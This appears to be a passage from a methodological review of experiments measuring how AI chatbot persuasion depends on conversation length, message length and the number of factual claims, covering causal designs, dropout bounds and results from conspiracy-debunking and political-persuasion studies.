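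A short calculation shows how strong the second of these effects can be. Suppose half of all posters have a 30 percent chance of being persuaded in every round, the other half have a 2 percent chance, and everyone keeps arguing until they are persuaded. The success rate in the first round is 16 percent. By the sixth round, most of the more persuadable posters have left, and the rate among those who remain is about 6 percent. No poster has become harder to persuade, but challengers appear to have become less persuasive.

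### Assigning length at random

The most direct remedy is to randomly assign how long each person talks. If researchers assign some people to three turns and others to ten, the difference between the groups' average attitudes afterwards is, apart from chance variation, the effect of assigning seven more turns.

Assigning conversation lengths works only if participants mostly keep to them. Those who don't should still count in the group they were assigned to, because moving them would reintroduce self-selection. If seven extra turns add 2 points and a tenth of the ten-turn group stops after three, the measured difference will be 1.8 points. This understates the effect of the extra turns, but it is a valid estimate of the effect of assigning them.

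The first three turns also need to be the same in both groups. A model told it has ten turns may make its best argument later, and a participant told the same may write less at the start. The experiment would then compare styles of conversation as well as lengths. Researchers can avoid this by telling neither the model nor the participant when the chat will end, although a sudden ending may annoy people.

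Costello and colleagues did not vary the number of turns, and neither did Lin and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant, but not the length of the chat.

### A random minimum or cap

Researchers who want to keep the freedom of an ordinary chat can randomize something that pushes people towards longer or shorter conversations without fixing the length. Statisticians call this an *instrument*. It could be a minimum or maximum number of turns, or a small payment for staying.

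Suppose that, when left alone, a quarter of participants leave after two turns, a quarter after four and half after seven. The average is five turns. A randomly chosen half of the sample must stay for at least six turns. In that group, the people who would have left after two or four turns now leave after six, and the average rises to 6.5. If the average attitude change is 9.0 points without the minimum and 9.6 with it, then

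effect per turn = (9.6 − 9.0)/(6.5 − 5.0) = 0.4 points

The calculation divides the difference in attitudes between two randomized groups by the difference in their chat length, so it doesn't compare people who chose long chats with people who chose short ones.

The estimate of 0.4 points per turn applies only to the turns that the minimum added, and only to the people whose chats it lengthened. A quarter of the sample gained turns three and four, and half gained turns five and six, so the later pair counts twice as much in the average. The estimate doesn't cover the seventh turn, but a cap would help measure its effect. If a cap of four turns cut the average to 3.5 turns and the attitude change to 8.7 points, the fifth, sixth and seventh turns would have added an average of 0.2 points each for the people who would otherwise have had them.

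The estimate is right only if the minimum affects attitudes solely by lengthening the chat, which may not be true. Someone who wants to leave and can't may become irritated with the chatbot and its arguments. If irritation reduced the average attitude change across the group by 0.3 points, the true effect of each extra turn would be 0.6 points rather than the estimated 0.4.

The minimum also must not shorten anyone's chat. A person who would have continued to seven turns might see the number six on the screen, treat it as a target and stop there.

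The instructions in the 2025 experiments are not a valid instrument for estimating the effect of chat length, even though they were randomly assigned and changed how long chats lasted. On average across the experiments, the fact-heavy instruction shortened chats by about 0.35 participant messages and raised persuasion by 2.3 points. Dividing the change in persuasion by the change in length implies that each extra message reduces persuasion by more than 6 points, which is absurd. The instruction persuaded people by changing the content of the chat, but the division attributes the whole effect to the small change in length.

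Even a good instrument needs a very large sample. If individuals' attitude changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting the 0.6-point difference in the example would take about 9,800 people per group. A stronger push would reduce that number but would probably also irritate more people. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report this kind of analysis.

### Using answers given before the chat

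An easier approach uses data that many studies already have. The researcher builds a statistical model that uses what each person said before the chat to predict how long they will talk, then compares people with the same prediction who talked for different lengths of time. Hackenburg and colleagues collected plenty of data for such a model. Before the chat, participants gave their age, education, politics, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their opinion, said how important the issue was to them, and explained their view in their own words.

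The comparison is fair only if people with the same prediction stay or leave for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as a ringing doorbell, and not because of unmeasured interest in the topic.

Adjusting for interest with an imperfect questionnaire may not reduce the bias at all. In the earlier example, interested people move 12 points in eight turns and uninterested people move 4 in two. If a question about interest sorts 80 percent of each group correctly, the people it labels interested will include some uninterested people, who leave after two turns having moved 4 points. The others stay for eight turns and move 12, so the slope within this group is still 1.3 points per turn. The slope is the same among the people labeled uninterested. The adjustment leaves the bias unchanged because all the remaining variation in length comes from interest that the question missed. It would help a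 little if doorbells and slow connections also caused some of the variation.

No set of questions can account for people leaving because the chatbot has just convinced them. Adjusting for what they say during the chat doesn't solve this, because the chatbot has already affected what they say.

Predicted length is more useful for finding out who is persuadable. Because the prediction uses only answers from before the chat, researchers can compare the persuasive chatbot with the neutral one among people predicted to talk for a long time, and still keep the benefits of randomization. They can do the same for people predicted to leave early. To avoid overfitting, they should fit the model on one part of the sample and apply it to another.

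If the persuasive effect were 12 points among participants predicted to have long chats and 4 among the rest, either self-selection or the extra turns could explain the difference. Randomly limiting some participants to two turns would distinguish between these explanations. If those predicted to have long chats still moved 12 points under the limit, the later turns were not responsible for the difference.

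### Grouping people by how long they would have stayed

*Principal stratification* sorts people into types by how they would behave under each version of an experiment, including the version they didn't get. Some people would have a long chat with either a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, some would have a short chat with either, and others would have a long chat with only one of them. A person's type is fixed before the chat begins, so comparing people of the same type avoids post-treatment bias.

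Researchers see each person with only one chatbot, so they can't observe how long that person would have talked to the other. Suppose 60 percent of people have a long chat with the persuasive chatbot and 45 percent with the neutral one. If nobody would talk longer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive one, then 45 percent would have a long chat with either, 15 percent (60 minus 45) would have one only with the persuasive chatbot, and 40 percent (100 minus 60) would have one with neither.

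But even when researchers know the shares, they can't tell from participants' behavior who belongs to which group. Of those who had long chats with the persuasive chatbot, three quarters would have stayed for either chatbot and a quarter only for the persuasive one. Researchers can assume that participants' answers from before the chat account for the difference between the two groups, which is much the same assumption as in the previous method. Otherwise they can only calculate the highest and lowest effects that fit the data.

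The assumption that nobody prefers the neutral chatbot is also doubtful. Some people would surely rather discuss cats than politics, even though chats with GPT-4o were longer on average when it talked about politics.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the method is narrower in scope than the dose-response curve. It estimates how much a persuasive chat changes people who would have talked for a long time anyway, but it can't show what would have happened if those people had stopped after two turns. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report an analysis that uses this method.

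### Allowing for people who drop out

In the goal-setting trial, Schimpf and colleagues required the questionnaire group to spend at least 20 minutes on the task. Of the 84 people in the whole trial who did not complete the first session, 53 came from that group, and the researchers attribute the high dropout to the minimum. But only the questionnaire had a minimum, so the tedium of filling in a form may also have contributed, and people might tolerate 20 minutes of conversation better.

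Dropout in the persuasion studies has been lower. In the 2025 study, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after being assigned to a version of the chat but before giving a final opinion. Because there was some evidence that the rate differed between versions, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with each missing opinion replaced by the one the person had given before the chat, and their key results barely changed. The replacement treats everyone who left as unpersuaded. That is a sensible guess, but some people may have left because the chatbot had annoyed them and pushed them further away.

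A *worst-case bound* gives the range an effect could fall in, whatever the people who dropped out would have scored. Suppose people who finish a persuasive chat average 60 on a 0–100 scale, people who finish a neutral chat average 51, and 3 percent of each group drop out. The persuasive effect could be as small as 5.7 points, if every dropout from the persuasive chat would have scored 0 and every dropout from the neutral chat 100, or as large as 11.7 points, if those scores were reversed.

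The range of possible effects widens by two points for each percentage point of dropout in both groups. About 6 percent of the American participants left the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, so the range is 12 points wide, while the estimated effect is less than 4 points. In the Canadian experiment, 1,530 of 1,694 people finished, and the range would be about 19 points wide. The platform saved only complete conversations, so the researchers could not tell in which round the others had left.

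Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that anyone who would finish a longer chat would also finish a shorter one. Suppose 95 percent of people finish a three-turn chat and 80 percent finish a ten-turn chat. On this assumption, 84 percent of the people who finished the three-turn chat would also have finished the ten-turn chat, and the other 16 percent would have given up on it.

Nobody knows which 16 percent of the people who finished the short chat would have quit the long one, so the researcher calculates the average under both extremes. If the short chat moved people 9 points on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10, removing the 16 percent who moved most leaves an average of 6.1. Removing the 16 percent who moved least leaves 11.9. If the people who finished the long chat moved 10 points on average, the effect of the seven extra turns lies between −1.9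 and 3.9 points. Simply comparing 10 with 9 would suggest a gain of one point, but with this much dropout the researcher can't tell from the data whether the longer chat was more persuasive.

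## Experiments that set how much conversation people get

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning some people no persuasive conversation, some a single message and others several turns. Several teams have done this, mostly to find out whether dialogue matters at all, but their results also indicate how much of a conversation's effect comes from the AI's first message.

### One message or three turns

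Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, made the closest comparison. Their second study repeated their earlier conspiracy-theory design with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and randomly assigned the 903 American adults in the analysis to three groups. One group of 336 had the three-turn debunking dialogue. Another 364 people read a single message from the model that answered their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and could not reply. The remaining 203, the control group, chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system or whether cats are better than dogs.

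The model had the same instructions for the single message as for the dialogue, plus one sentence telling it not to end with a question. The single message should therefore closely resemble the first reply the same person would have received in the dialogue. However, one group expected to read a message and the other expected to take part in a conversation.

| Group | Belief before | Belief after | Effect compared with control (95% interval) | Believers who ended below 50 |
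| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-turn dialogue | 80.5 | 65.9 | 13.1 (9.7 to 16.5) | 23% |
| Single message | 80.8 | 69.1 | 10.3 (6.9 to 13.7) | 17% |
| Control | 80.6 | 79.2 | – | 2% |

The share of the dialogue's effect that one message achieved is

share = effect of the message / effect of the dialogue = 10.3/13.1 = 79%

Both effects are measured against the control group, whose belief fell by 1.4 points without any persuasion. The 95% interval for the first message's share of the effect runs from 58% to 101%, so that message could account for anything from just over half of the effect to all of it.

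The second and third messages, and participants' replies between them, added 2.8 points (interval −0.1 to 5.7). This difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' planned analysis (p = 0.081). In a later analysis, they estimated a 97% probability that the dialogue worked better than the message, a 71% probability that it was better by more than 2 points, and a 7% probability that it was better by more than 5. The study was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of two or three. The later turns probably helped a little, but almost certainly much less than the first message.

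More people dropped out of the dialogue (18 of 354) than out of the single-message group (3 of 367). Five of the 18 never received a message because the connection to the model failed. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unpersuaded, the effects were 12.5 points for the dialogue and 10.3 for the single message, and the message's share of the dialogue's effect rose to 82%. Even in the worst case, where all 18 would have ended with belief at 100 and all three at 0, average belief would still have been 0.9 points lower in the dialogue group. Dropout alone therefore can't explain the dialogue's small advantage, although chance still could.

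The single message made 19 factual claims on average and came with 10.3 points of belief change, or 0.54 points per claim. The AI's three messages in the dialogue made 44 claims between them, and the additional 25 came with 2.8 more points, or 0.11 each. Concrete, checkable statements about events, records or physical evidence made up 37% of the claims in the single messages and 36% in the dialogues, so vaguer claims don't explain the smaller gain from the later messages. Those messages may have repeated earlier points or dealt with less important ones, or participants may have stopped taking in new facts. The claim counts don't show which of these happened.

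These results rule out some simple shapes for the start of the curve. One turn has 33% of the effect of three on a linear curve, 50% on the basic logarithmic curve, b ln(1 + d), and 57% on a saturating curve where each turn closes half the remaining gap. All three figures are below the interval of 58% to 101%, though the last is only just below it. When a strong model has already read a person's reasons, the first turn therefore accounts for more of the effect than it would on any of these curves.

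Participants gave their second rating immediately after the message or dialogue. If replying to the AI helps people remember its arguments, the later turns could matter more after a few weeks than they did right away.

### A 200-word text or a longer chat

Hackenburg and colleagues found a clearer advantage for conversation in their 2025 study of political persuasion among British adults. In the first and third experiments, they assigned some participants to read a 200-word persuasive text instead of chatting. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.94 points more than a text by the same model, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

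These percentages show how much more persuasive the conversation was than the text. If the conversation was 1.41 times as persuasive, the text was 1/1.41, or 71%, as persuasive as the conversation. For GPT-4.5, the figure is 1/1.52, or 66%. Dividing each gain in points by its percentage gives the text's approximate effect.

| Study and model | Length of the conversation | Effect of conversation | Effect of one message | Message's share |
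| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026, GPT-5.2 | 3 turns | 13.1 | 10.3 | 79% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | 2–10 turns | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4.5 | 2–10 turns | 10.5 | 6.9 | 66% |

The British comparison used randomly assigned groups, so it is a fair test of offering people a chat instead of a text. But participants decided when to leave the chat, so the 71% and 66% figures compare one text with conversations of varying length, which averaged about seven turns across the study. They don't measure the effect of any particular number of turns.

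A static text is also only a rough stand-in for a first turn, because it has to make the whole case at once, whereas a chatbot can begin with a question or a single point. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 668,823 AI messages, or about 0.7 per message. A 200-word argument probably contains more. If so, the first turn of these chats contained less of the argument than the static text did, and its share of the total effect was below 71% or 66%.

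The static text might also understate the effect of the first turn, because it can't respond to what a person has just typed. This probably matters less, since giving the models in the same study information about the participant raised persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, although answering someone's actual objection may help more than knowing their age or politics.

Static texts had a smaller share of the effect in the study with longer conversations, as would be expected if people keep changing their views after the third turn. But the American messages answered each person's own reasons, made many claims, and concerned conspiracy theories instead of policies. These differences could produce the same pattern even if the extra turns had no effect.

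### When conversation added nothing detectable

In Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a six-turn conversation was no more persuasive than one message. The team ran two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, except when that view was neutral. A little over 300 people in each experiment received each of the following treatments:

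- a generic message, the same in purpose for everyone
- a message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly for its position
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

Participants in the conversations had to complete exactly six turns. One control group read a message, and the other had a six-turn chat about board games.

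Nearly every treatment changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points where the effect was clear. The two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. In the interview, the model was instructed not to introduce new arguments, so participants didn't hear the case for the other side, and six turns of this kind of discussion can evidently change attitudes less than one good paragraph.

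Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the treatments made different arguments. They had GPT-4o summarize each text or conversation in one sentence, and the summaries largely overlapped, so the direct conversation made roughly the same main case as the messages. But a one-sentence summary can't show how much evidence supported that case. The six turns may have contained more evidence than one message, or the same amount spread over several replies.

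A smaller experiment in Israel produced even closer results for reading and chatting. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked participants five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether the state should tax foods high in saturated fat. Fifty people then read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question, and another 50 discussed all five with a GPT-4 chatbot on Telegram. Afterwards, the reading group changed 46 of its 250 answers (18.4%) and the chat group changed 48 of 250 (19.2%).

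This similarity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval for the difference of about −6 to 8 percentage points, and it should be wider because each person gave five answers. The figures also count every changed answer, including changes away from the AI's position. The researchers chose that position at random for each participant, so the AI often argued for what the person already thought.

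There was also no group that simply answered the questions twice, so we can't tell how much of the chat's effect the paragraph achieved. Dividing 18.4 by 19.2 gives 96%, but people would have changed some answers without the chat or the paragraph. If 10% of answers would have changed regardless, the share would be 8.4/9.2, or 91%. If 17% would have, it would be 1.4/2.2, or 64%.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to hold the arguments constant. Participants who agreed or disagreed that the United States should admit fewer immigrants either read a list of arguments for a more moderate position or chatted with GPT-4o, whose instructions contained the same list. Participants in both conditions moved towards the middle of a seven-point scale, reducing polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between the conditions.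 Participants enjoyed the chat more and felt it dealt better with their concerns.

Readers of the list saw every argument at once, so a longer chat could add little prepared material. Walter's experiment therefore tests conversation as a format more than it tests a large dose against a small one. It also lacked a group that received no persuasion. Because Walter had excluded people who began at the exact midpoint, careless or uncertain answers the second time would tend to look like moderation in both groups and make their effects seem more alike.

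*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) also compared static statements with chatbots, in a study of 266 people. Their opinions barely changed in any condition, so the study can't show how much of a conversation's effect a static statement achieves.

### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is that conversation added about 3 points in the British experiments but nothing detectable in the American ones on immigration and schools. Sample size explains only part of this difference. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have detected a gain of 3.

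They might have missed a gain that was the same in percentage terms as in the other studies. Suppose their single message moved people 3 points. A conversation 27% more persuasive, as in the conspiracy study, would add 0.8 points, and one 41% or 52% more persuasive, as in the British study, would add 1.2 or 1.6. Most of that range is too small for their experiments to detect. Their result is therefore evidence against a fixed gain of several points from conversation, but is compatible with one message achieving 70% or 80% of a conversation's effect.

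It is unclear why every treatment in those experiments was so weak. GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which may explain some of it. The difference in models can't explain everything, because Walter also used GPT-4o and found no advantage for conversation. However, that experiment had fewer than 300 people in each of its two groups, so it could have missed an advantage of 3 points. The questions may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues asked how far people agreed with the specific position the AI had defended. The American researchers averaged three broader questions, such as whether the government should spend more on border security, and an argument about one part of immigration policy might have little effect on people's views of the others.

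The models' instructions seem the most likely reason for a smaller advantage from conversation. Argyle and colleagues told the model to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, and their treatments lasted a few minutes at most. They kept the conversations short on purpose and write that longer ones might give different results. The British chats lasted nine minutes on average, and some of the models were told to provide as many facts as possible.

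On this reading, a conversation persuades people more than a message when its extra turns contain new arguments and evidence. That fits the weak results of the motivational interview and Walter's finding that a chat and a text with the same arguments had similar effects. But this is an inference from comparing studies, since none of these experiments varied the number of turns separately from the amount of new material.

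### The missing lengths

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different numbers of turns with a persuasive chatbot. Researchers who fix the length give everyone in a study the same number of turns, ranging from three in the conspiracy and election experiments to ten in the sessions run by Carrillo and colleagues. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), conversations with GPT-5 had four turns and a ten-minute limit.

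The best available design therefore compares no persuasion, one message and three turns of conversation. Very different curves can fit these three points. The table counts the single message as one turn and shows how the 2026 conspiracy result could continue beyond three turns.

| What happens after the first turn | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 6 turns | 10 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
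| Gains soon stop: 13.2(1 − 0.22^d) | 10.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Gains shrink slowly: 2.58 ln(1 + 53.5d) | 10.3 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Every turn adds the same: 10.3 + 1.4(d − 1) | 10.3 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 22.9 |

In the first row, the persuasive effect levels off by the third turn. In the last row, a ten-turn conversation is 75% more persuasive than a three-turn one. Both rows fit the data equally well because their constants were chosen to match it.

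The curve with slowly shrinking gains implies that one message would achieve 67% of the effect of seven turns, and the curve that soon levels off implies 78%. The British figures of 71% and 66% are closer to 67%. This is only weak evidence that gains continue, because the British texts differed so much from a first turn.

The three points are also uncertain. The two later messages could have added anything from nothing to 5.7 points, or up to about 2.9 points each. If each turn from the fourth to the tenth added that much, those seven turns would produce another 20 points of change. If the two later messages added nothing, three turns would already be more than necessary.

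How belief changed between one turn and three is just as unclear, because Costello and colleagues had no two-turn group. The second message may have produced the whole gain, or the third may have done so by answering an objection that people raised only after reading the second. Belief change could also have peaked after the second message and begun to reverse by the third, in which case comparing one turn with three would show only a small gain and miss the larger one before it.

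A trial could separate some of these possibilities without being especially large. If ratings vary as much as they did in the conspiracy study, about 770 people per group would be enough to detect the 3.1-point gain between three turns and ten that the slowly shrinking curve predicts. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 7,400 people per group. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants across their three experiments.

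## Experiments that change how much the AI says per turn

Experiments can separate the effect of extra turns from that of new material by changing how much the AI says per turn while keeping the number of turns about the same. If people change their minds just as much when the AI says less, most of the persuasion may come from the back-and-forth itself. If they change their minds less, the number of turns is a poor measure of how much persuasion they received, and the number of words or claims may be a better one.

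### An AI slowed to human speed

The main experiment of this kind is Study 2 of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper. In Study 1, AI models had persuaded people more than championship debaters did, and the researchers suspected that this was because the models could write so much so quickly. To test this, they randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI limited to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed, an unrestricted AI, a debater, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic.

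To slow the AI down, the researchers held back each reply for a random time that averaged 92 seconds. Shortening its messages was harder, because some models regularly wrote more than they were told to and others wrote less. Each day, the researchers therefore gave each model a new target length:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted by the end of the experiment (51 words), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample they had collected. The final average will be p × M + (1 − p) × next target. Setting this equal to E and solving for the target gives the formula above.

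For example, a model that has averaged 65 words halfway through gets a target of (51 − 0.5 × 65)/0.5, or 37 words, which would bring its overall average to 51. Late errors are harder to correct because a model that still averages 55 words when 90 percent of the sample is in would need to write 15-word messages from then on. The final average in the experiment was 55 words, slightly above the target of 51. The method controls only the average, so the messages in any one chat could be longer or shorter than a debater's.

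The debaters in Study 2 had also taken part in Study 1. Before returning, they spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier chats.

| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before each message | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
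| Words per conversation | about 1,900 | about 350 | about 280 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Persuasive effect (points) | 13.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The words per conversation, the debaters' claims and the slowed AI's effect are simple calculations from the published averages. The slowed AI moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

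By a calculation the paper does not report, the slowed AI kept about 70% of the effect (9.7 of the 13.9 points) while writing about 18% as many words as the unrestricted AI and making about 32% as many claims. Given the uncertainty in the 4.2-point drop, the share could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. The other 1,550 or so words in an unrestricted chat therefore added something, but less than the first 350.

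### Turns and minutes

The number of turns can't explain these results. The two AI conditions had almost the same number of turns, but one was clearly more persuasive. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI in 4.7 turns, compared with the AI's 6.4. If every turn had the same effect, the debaters would have been about a quarter less persuasive than the slowed AI.

Participants could leave after two turns, so the similar turn counts were an outcome rather than part of the design. People who stayed with the slow AI may have differed from those who stayed with the fast one. But the researchers assigned the conditions at random and compared averages that included both short and long chats, so 4.2 points is still a fair estimate of the restrictions' effect.

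Turns are also hard to compare between studies because the amount of information per turn varies so much. AI messages averaged 0.7 claims in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues and 2.0 in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issue positions. The average was probably higher because the 2026 study used a newer model. The unrestricted AI in the slowed-AI experiment made about 5.7 claims per message, and GPT-5.2 made almost 15 in the three-turn debunking dialogues that Costello and colleagues ran.

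Some of this variation may come from how each team counted claims. Even so, the single debunking message in that last study contained 19 claims, more than three times as many as an average seven-turn chat in the 2025 study, so one turn can deliver a larger dose than seven.

Measuring chats in minutes is no better. The slowed AI's pauses added nearly ten minutes of waiting, so its chats probably lasted at least as long as the unrestricted ones, yet people changed their minds less. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a participant would need about eight minutes to read everything the unrestricted AI wrote and a minute and a half for the slowed AI's messages.

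So spending more time with a chatbot doesn't by itself persuade people, though reading time might matter. This experiment can't separate the effect of reading time from that of word count, because more text takes longer to read. A company that measured its chatbot's influence by the length of each visit would count time spent waiting the same as time spent reading the chatbot's arguments.

### Counting claims

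Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of fact-checkable claims explains most of the AI's advantage. In their first two 2026 studies, they compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders. With the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between the groups (R² = 0.89).

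The correlation was just as strong among human persuaders alone (0.89) and among AI conditions alone (0.90). The human figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only four groups. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6 percent of the time.

In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Counting only the accurate claims made the fit worse (R² = 0.75), which suggests that inaccurate claims persuaded people too.

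Making the AI's replies slower and shorter also lowered participants' ratings of its argument strength and of how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. This pattern fits the idea that the restrictions mainly removed information, although people who are less persuaded for any reason may also rate the arguments as weaker.

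The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers similar evidence from a much larger sample. Among the eight instructions it compared, those that led the models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, with a very wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion. Among models that had gone through their developers' own full training, it accounted for 75%.

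### Does each extra claim add less?

In the 2025 study, persuasion was 0.30 points higher for each additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). In the slowed-AI experiment, the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed AI and moved people 4.2 points more, or 0.17 points per additional claim (0.11 to 0.22 if the claim counts are exact). The debunking experiment with GPT-5.2 provides a third figure by comparing one message with three turns.

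| Comparison | Claims per conversation | Extra effect per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight instructions, 2025 study | 5.6 on average | 0.30 |
| Slowed and unrestricted AI | 12 to 37 | 0.17 |
| One message and three turns, conspiracy beliefs | 19 to 44 | 0.11 |

The extra effect per claim is smaller where conversations already contain more claims. This is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't prove them, because the comparisons also differ in models, topics and methods of counting claims. The third figure is especially uncertain, since the true effect of the extra turns could have been zero.

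The relationship between claim count and persuasion also differs between studies, so a claim count from one study can't predict how persuasive a chat will be in another. The average chat in the 2025 study contained 5.6 claims and moved people 9.4 points, while the slowed AI made about 12 claims and moved them 9.7. The most persuasive conditions in the 2025 study had an estimated effect of 15.9 points with 22 claims, a larger effect than the unrestricted AI had with 37.

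Hackenburg and colleagues give three reasons why more claims might persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, a larger number might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They can't tell these explanations apart from their data.

The choice matters for longer conversations. Suppose each claim has a 9% chance of convincing a person who can be convinced. Then 12 claims would convince 68% of such people, and 37 would convince 97%. The first figure is 70% of the second, which matches the share of the effect that the slowed AI kept. In this case, another 37 claims would add only about 0.4 points, whereas they would add about 6 if each new claim continued to add 0.17 points.

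### Other explanations for the drop

The experiment changed message length and delay together, so either could have reduced persuasion. People who wait a minute and a half for each reply have time to think of objections, and they may also get bored or start doing something else. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate and argue against its claims.

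Separating the effect of message length from that of delay would take two more groups, one that received short messages immediately and one that received long messages after a delay. If the short, immediate messages moved people about 10 points and the long, delayed ones about 14, length would explain the difference. The opposite result would mean the delay was responsible. Neither study by Hackenburg and colleagues included these groups.

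The researchers assigned a word limit and a delay, or an instruction to use facts, and the number of claims changed as a result, but they did not assign the number of claims itself. A 55-word message has less room for claims, and also less room to explain them, connect them to what the person has said or answer an objection fully.

The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies they went from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made more than twice as many claims. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the slowed AI in the analysis, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI ones, though this could be due to chance (−0.1 to 3.0).

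In the 2025 study, reward modeling raised persuasion by 2.3 points with the open-source models but added only 1.15 claims per chat. That is 2 points per extra claim, almost seven times the 0.30 points associated with each claim elsewhere in the study, so the extra claims probably explain little of the gain. The replies that the reward model picked may have contained better claims or presented them better.

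### Shorter replies without the delay

Costello and colleagues shortened an AI's replies without deliberately slowing them down. In an earlier experiment included in their 2026 paper, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each had a three-turn conversation about it with GPT-4. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions, and in one version they told it to keep its responses as short as possible while still being persuasive.

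In these concise chats, the AI wrote 588 words and made 17.7 claims on average, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims under the usual debunking instructions. Being more concise did not make the AI detectably less persuasive, and belief fell slightly more in the concise chats.

| Instruction to the AI | People | Claims | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
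| Persuade as concisely as possible | 137 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Persuade (usual instructions) | 333 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 127 | 33.2 | 11.6 |

After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the researchers estimated that the concise version reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the usual one, though the interval ran from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it can't show that the two versions were equally persuasive.

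The interval limits how much the missing claims could have mattered. The concise version made 8.5 fewer claims, which would reduce the effect by 1.4 points at 0.17 points per claim (just inside the interval) or by about 2.6 points at 0.30 points per claim (outside it). So the result is hard to reconcile with the per-claim figure from the 2025 study, at least for conspiracy beliefs and this number of claims.

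The model also selected what to leave out, and ratings of its first messages suggest that it cut back heavily on building rapport but only slightly on evidence and rebuttals. A person who asks a chatbot for shorter answers may therefore get most of the persuasive material in fewer words.

This result conflicts with the slowed-AI experiment less than it seems to. The concise replies still averaged 196 words, down from about 409, whereas the slowed AI's replies averaged 55, down from 294. Halving a 400-word reply may remove mostly padding, but cutting a 300-word reply by four fifths must remove some of the argument. The concise AI also replied without a long delay, which could be another reason it did not become less persuasive.

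Among the three versions that allowed facts, persuasion did not rise with the number of claims. The chats with the fewest claims had the smallest effect by far, but the researchers had told the model in those chats not to use any evidence or reasoning, and only about one in ten of its claims was specific and checkable. The result therefore doesn't show how persuasive ordinary debunking would be if it made only a few claims.

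Costello and colleagues also compared 1,963 individual conversations from their two 2026 experiments. Each additional specific, checkable claim was associated with almost no change in persuasion (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). The upper limit is well below 0.17. But the AI was replying to what people wrote, so people who raised many objections may have received more such claims and still been hard to convince, which would hide a real benefit of extra claims.

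Some of the AI's claims reasoned about what would follow if the conspiracy theory were true, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for decades. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such claims was associated with 1.5 points more belief change. The researchers suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than the number of facts.

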